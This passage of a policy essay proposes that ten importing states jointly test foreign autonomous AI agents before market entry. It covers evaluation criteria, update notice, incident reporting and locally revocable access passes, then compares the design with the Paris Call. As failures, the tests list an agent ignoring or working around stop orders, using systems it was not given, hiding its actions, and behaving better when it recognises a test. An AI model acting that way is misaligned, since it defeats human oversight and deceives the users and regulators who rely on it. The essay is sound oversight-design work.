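Suppose that ten importing states agree on the same terms for foreign autonomous agents, and that each gives the developer $120 million a year in profit, as in the invented example used earlier. If one full test costs the developer $100 million in staff, computing and delay, meeting a single host's demand for it would use up most of a year's profit from that host. If all ten hosts accept the same test, the developer spends the same $100 million to keep $1.2 billion a year in profit.

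Two government laboratories in different member states examine each agent. The group assigns them by lot, so the maker cannot choose a lenient one, as it could under EU type approval. Members without a laboratory pay a share of the costs and receive the results. The laboratories publish their methods and main findings, which the Dutch vehicle authority did not do for Tesla. If they do not finish within 60 days, the agent may enter for low-risk work, such as drafting text, but may not handle payments, patient records or industrial controls.

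**What counts as failure.** The laboratories run the agent in a simulated company network, give it ordinary tasks and sometimes order it to stop halfway. The agent fails if it

- ignores a stop order or works around it;
- uses passwords or systems that nobody gave it permission to use;
- hides what it has done from the user; or
- gives practical help, with its safeguards on, towards a weapon of mass destruction or an attack on infrastructure.

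The maker also fails if it denies the laboratories the access they need or sells a version different from the one they tested. The group publishes these criteria beforehand so that a refused maker, unlike Polestar, knows what to fix. It can apply again once it has done so.

If the agent completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure, the laboratories can be about 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than one run in 1,000. Even so, an agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day in a country could fail up to 100 times a day. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the agent does not behave better because it recognises a test. The test can therefore catch gross faults, but the other conditions are needed to deal with the rest.

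**Updates and incidents.** The maker gives 30 days' notice before changing the underlying model, giving the agent new powers or weakening its safeguards. It installs urgent security repairs immediately and the laboratories check them afterwards, which avoids a testing queue like the one India created for cameras. The maker reports serious incidents to all ten states within three days of discovering them, wherever they happen.

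**Local shutdown.** A host country cannot turn off a server abroad, but it can control what an agent may do on the host's territory. Each agent would need a digital pass issued by a company under local law, and hospitals, banks and public offices would admit only agents with a valid pass. If the host cancels the pass, the agent loses access to those systems at once. A hacker or a panicking minister could misuse this power and halt useful work across the country. The host should therefore require two officials to approve a shutdown, and hospitals should practise working without the agents. Cancelling passes would not stop agents run by criminals, who would not apply for one.

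A member could defect by admitting an agent before the test is finished, to give its companies a head start. It could also run a lenient laboratory, which is one reason to use two laboratories. Its security service might secretly use an untested agent, and the other members would struggle to find out. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security rules because governments often do not publish them, so an outsider cannot tell whether a country has secret rules or none. The group should probably exempt security services openly, since it could not enforce a ban on them.

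Pressure from the supplier country is the most serious danger. According to Stanford FSI's memo, Washington might respond to a coalition by making deals with its members one at a time. A member offered guaranteed access to the best models or tariff relief would have good reason to leave. Leicht's exchange of data centres for access is one such deal.

The group can withstand such offers better if its demands cost the developer little. If a condition costs the developer $100 million, eight of the ten members could leave and the remaining two would still put $240 million at stake. If the group demanded safer training that cost $1 billion a year, it could lose only one member. Trager and colleagues' rule that members write the refusal into their own law would also help, because a government would then need its parliament's consent to accept a private offer. If the supplier country forbids its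 developers to share models with foreign laboratories, the group can test only the public version after release.

### Could the Paris Call carry these terms?

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and remains open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

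The text contains no conditions for market entry, but parts of it come close to the terms of the ten-state design.

| Term | What the Paris Call offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same test before entry | A common framework for evaluation, with published findings. Developers support outside tests "where appropriate" | A duty to pass, and a refusal if the model fails |
| Notice of major updates | Disclosure of abilities, limits and known risks | Any notice period |
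| Incident reports | Recognition of the value of sharing information on serious incidents | A duty to report, and a deadline |
| Local shutdown | Developers can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | A switch that the host controls |

The Paris Call goes further on internal use than any importing country could on its own, though it relies on developers to keep their word. The French safety group CeSIA fairly criticizes the call for lacking enforcement and shared limits on risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

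The call could gain force from its signatories' commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. If several governments adopted the same entry test in their own law, the companies that signed would find it awkward to oppose. Unlike a voluntary declaration, the test would also bind companies that did not sign, such as Google and Meta, if they wanted to sell agents in those countries.

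Of the nine governments, France, Finland and the Netherlands probably could not add a national test for general-purpose models, because the AI Act leaves supervision of those models to the European Commission, which can already order a model's withdrawal. Norway usually follows EU market rules. Britain, Canada and Japan are freer to act, and all three have public institutes that test AI models, so they could begin with a common test and let the others join.

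Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027. The United States and China, both G20 members, did not sign the Paris Call, so a text acceptable to both is unlikely to include a common promise to refuse their models. A smaller group that had already run the test for a year could at least bring its results to the meeting.
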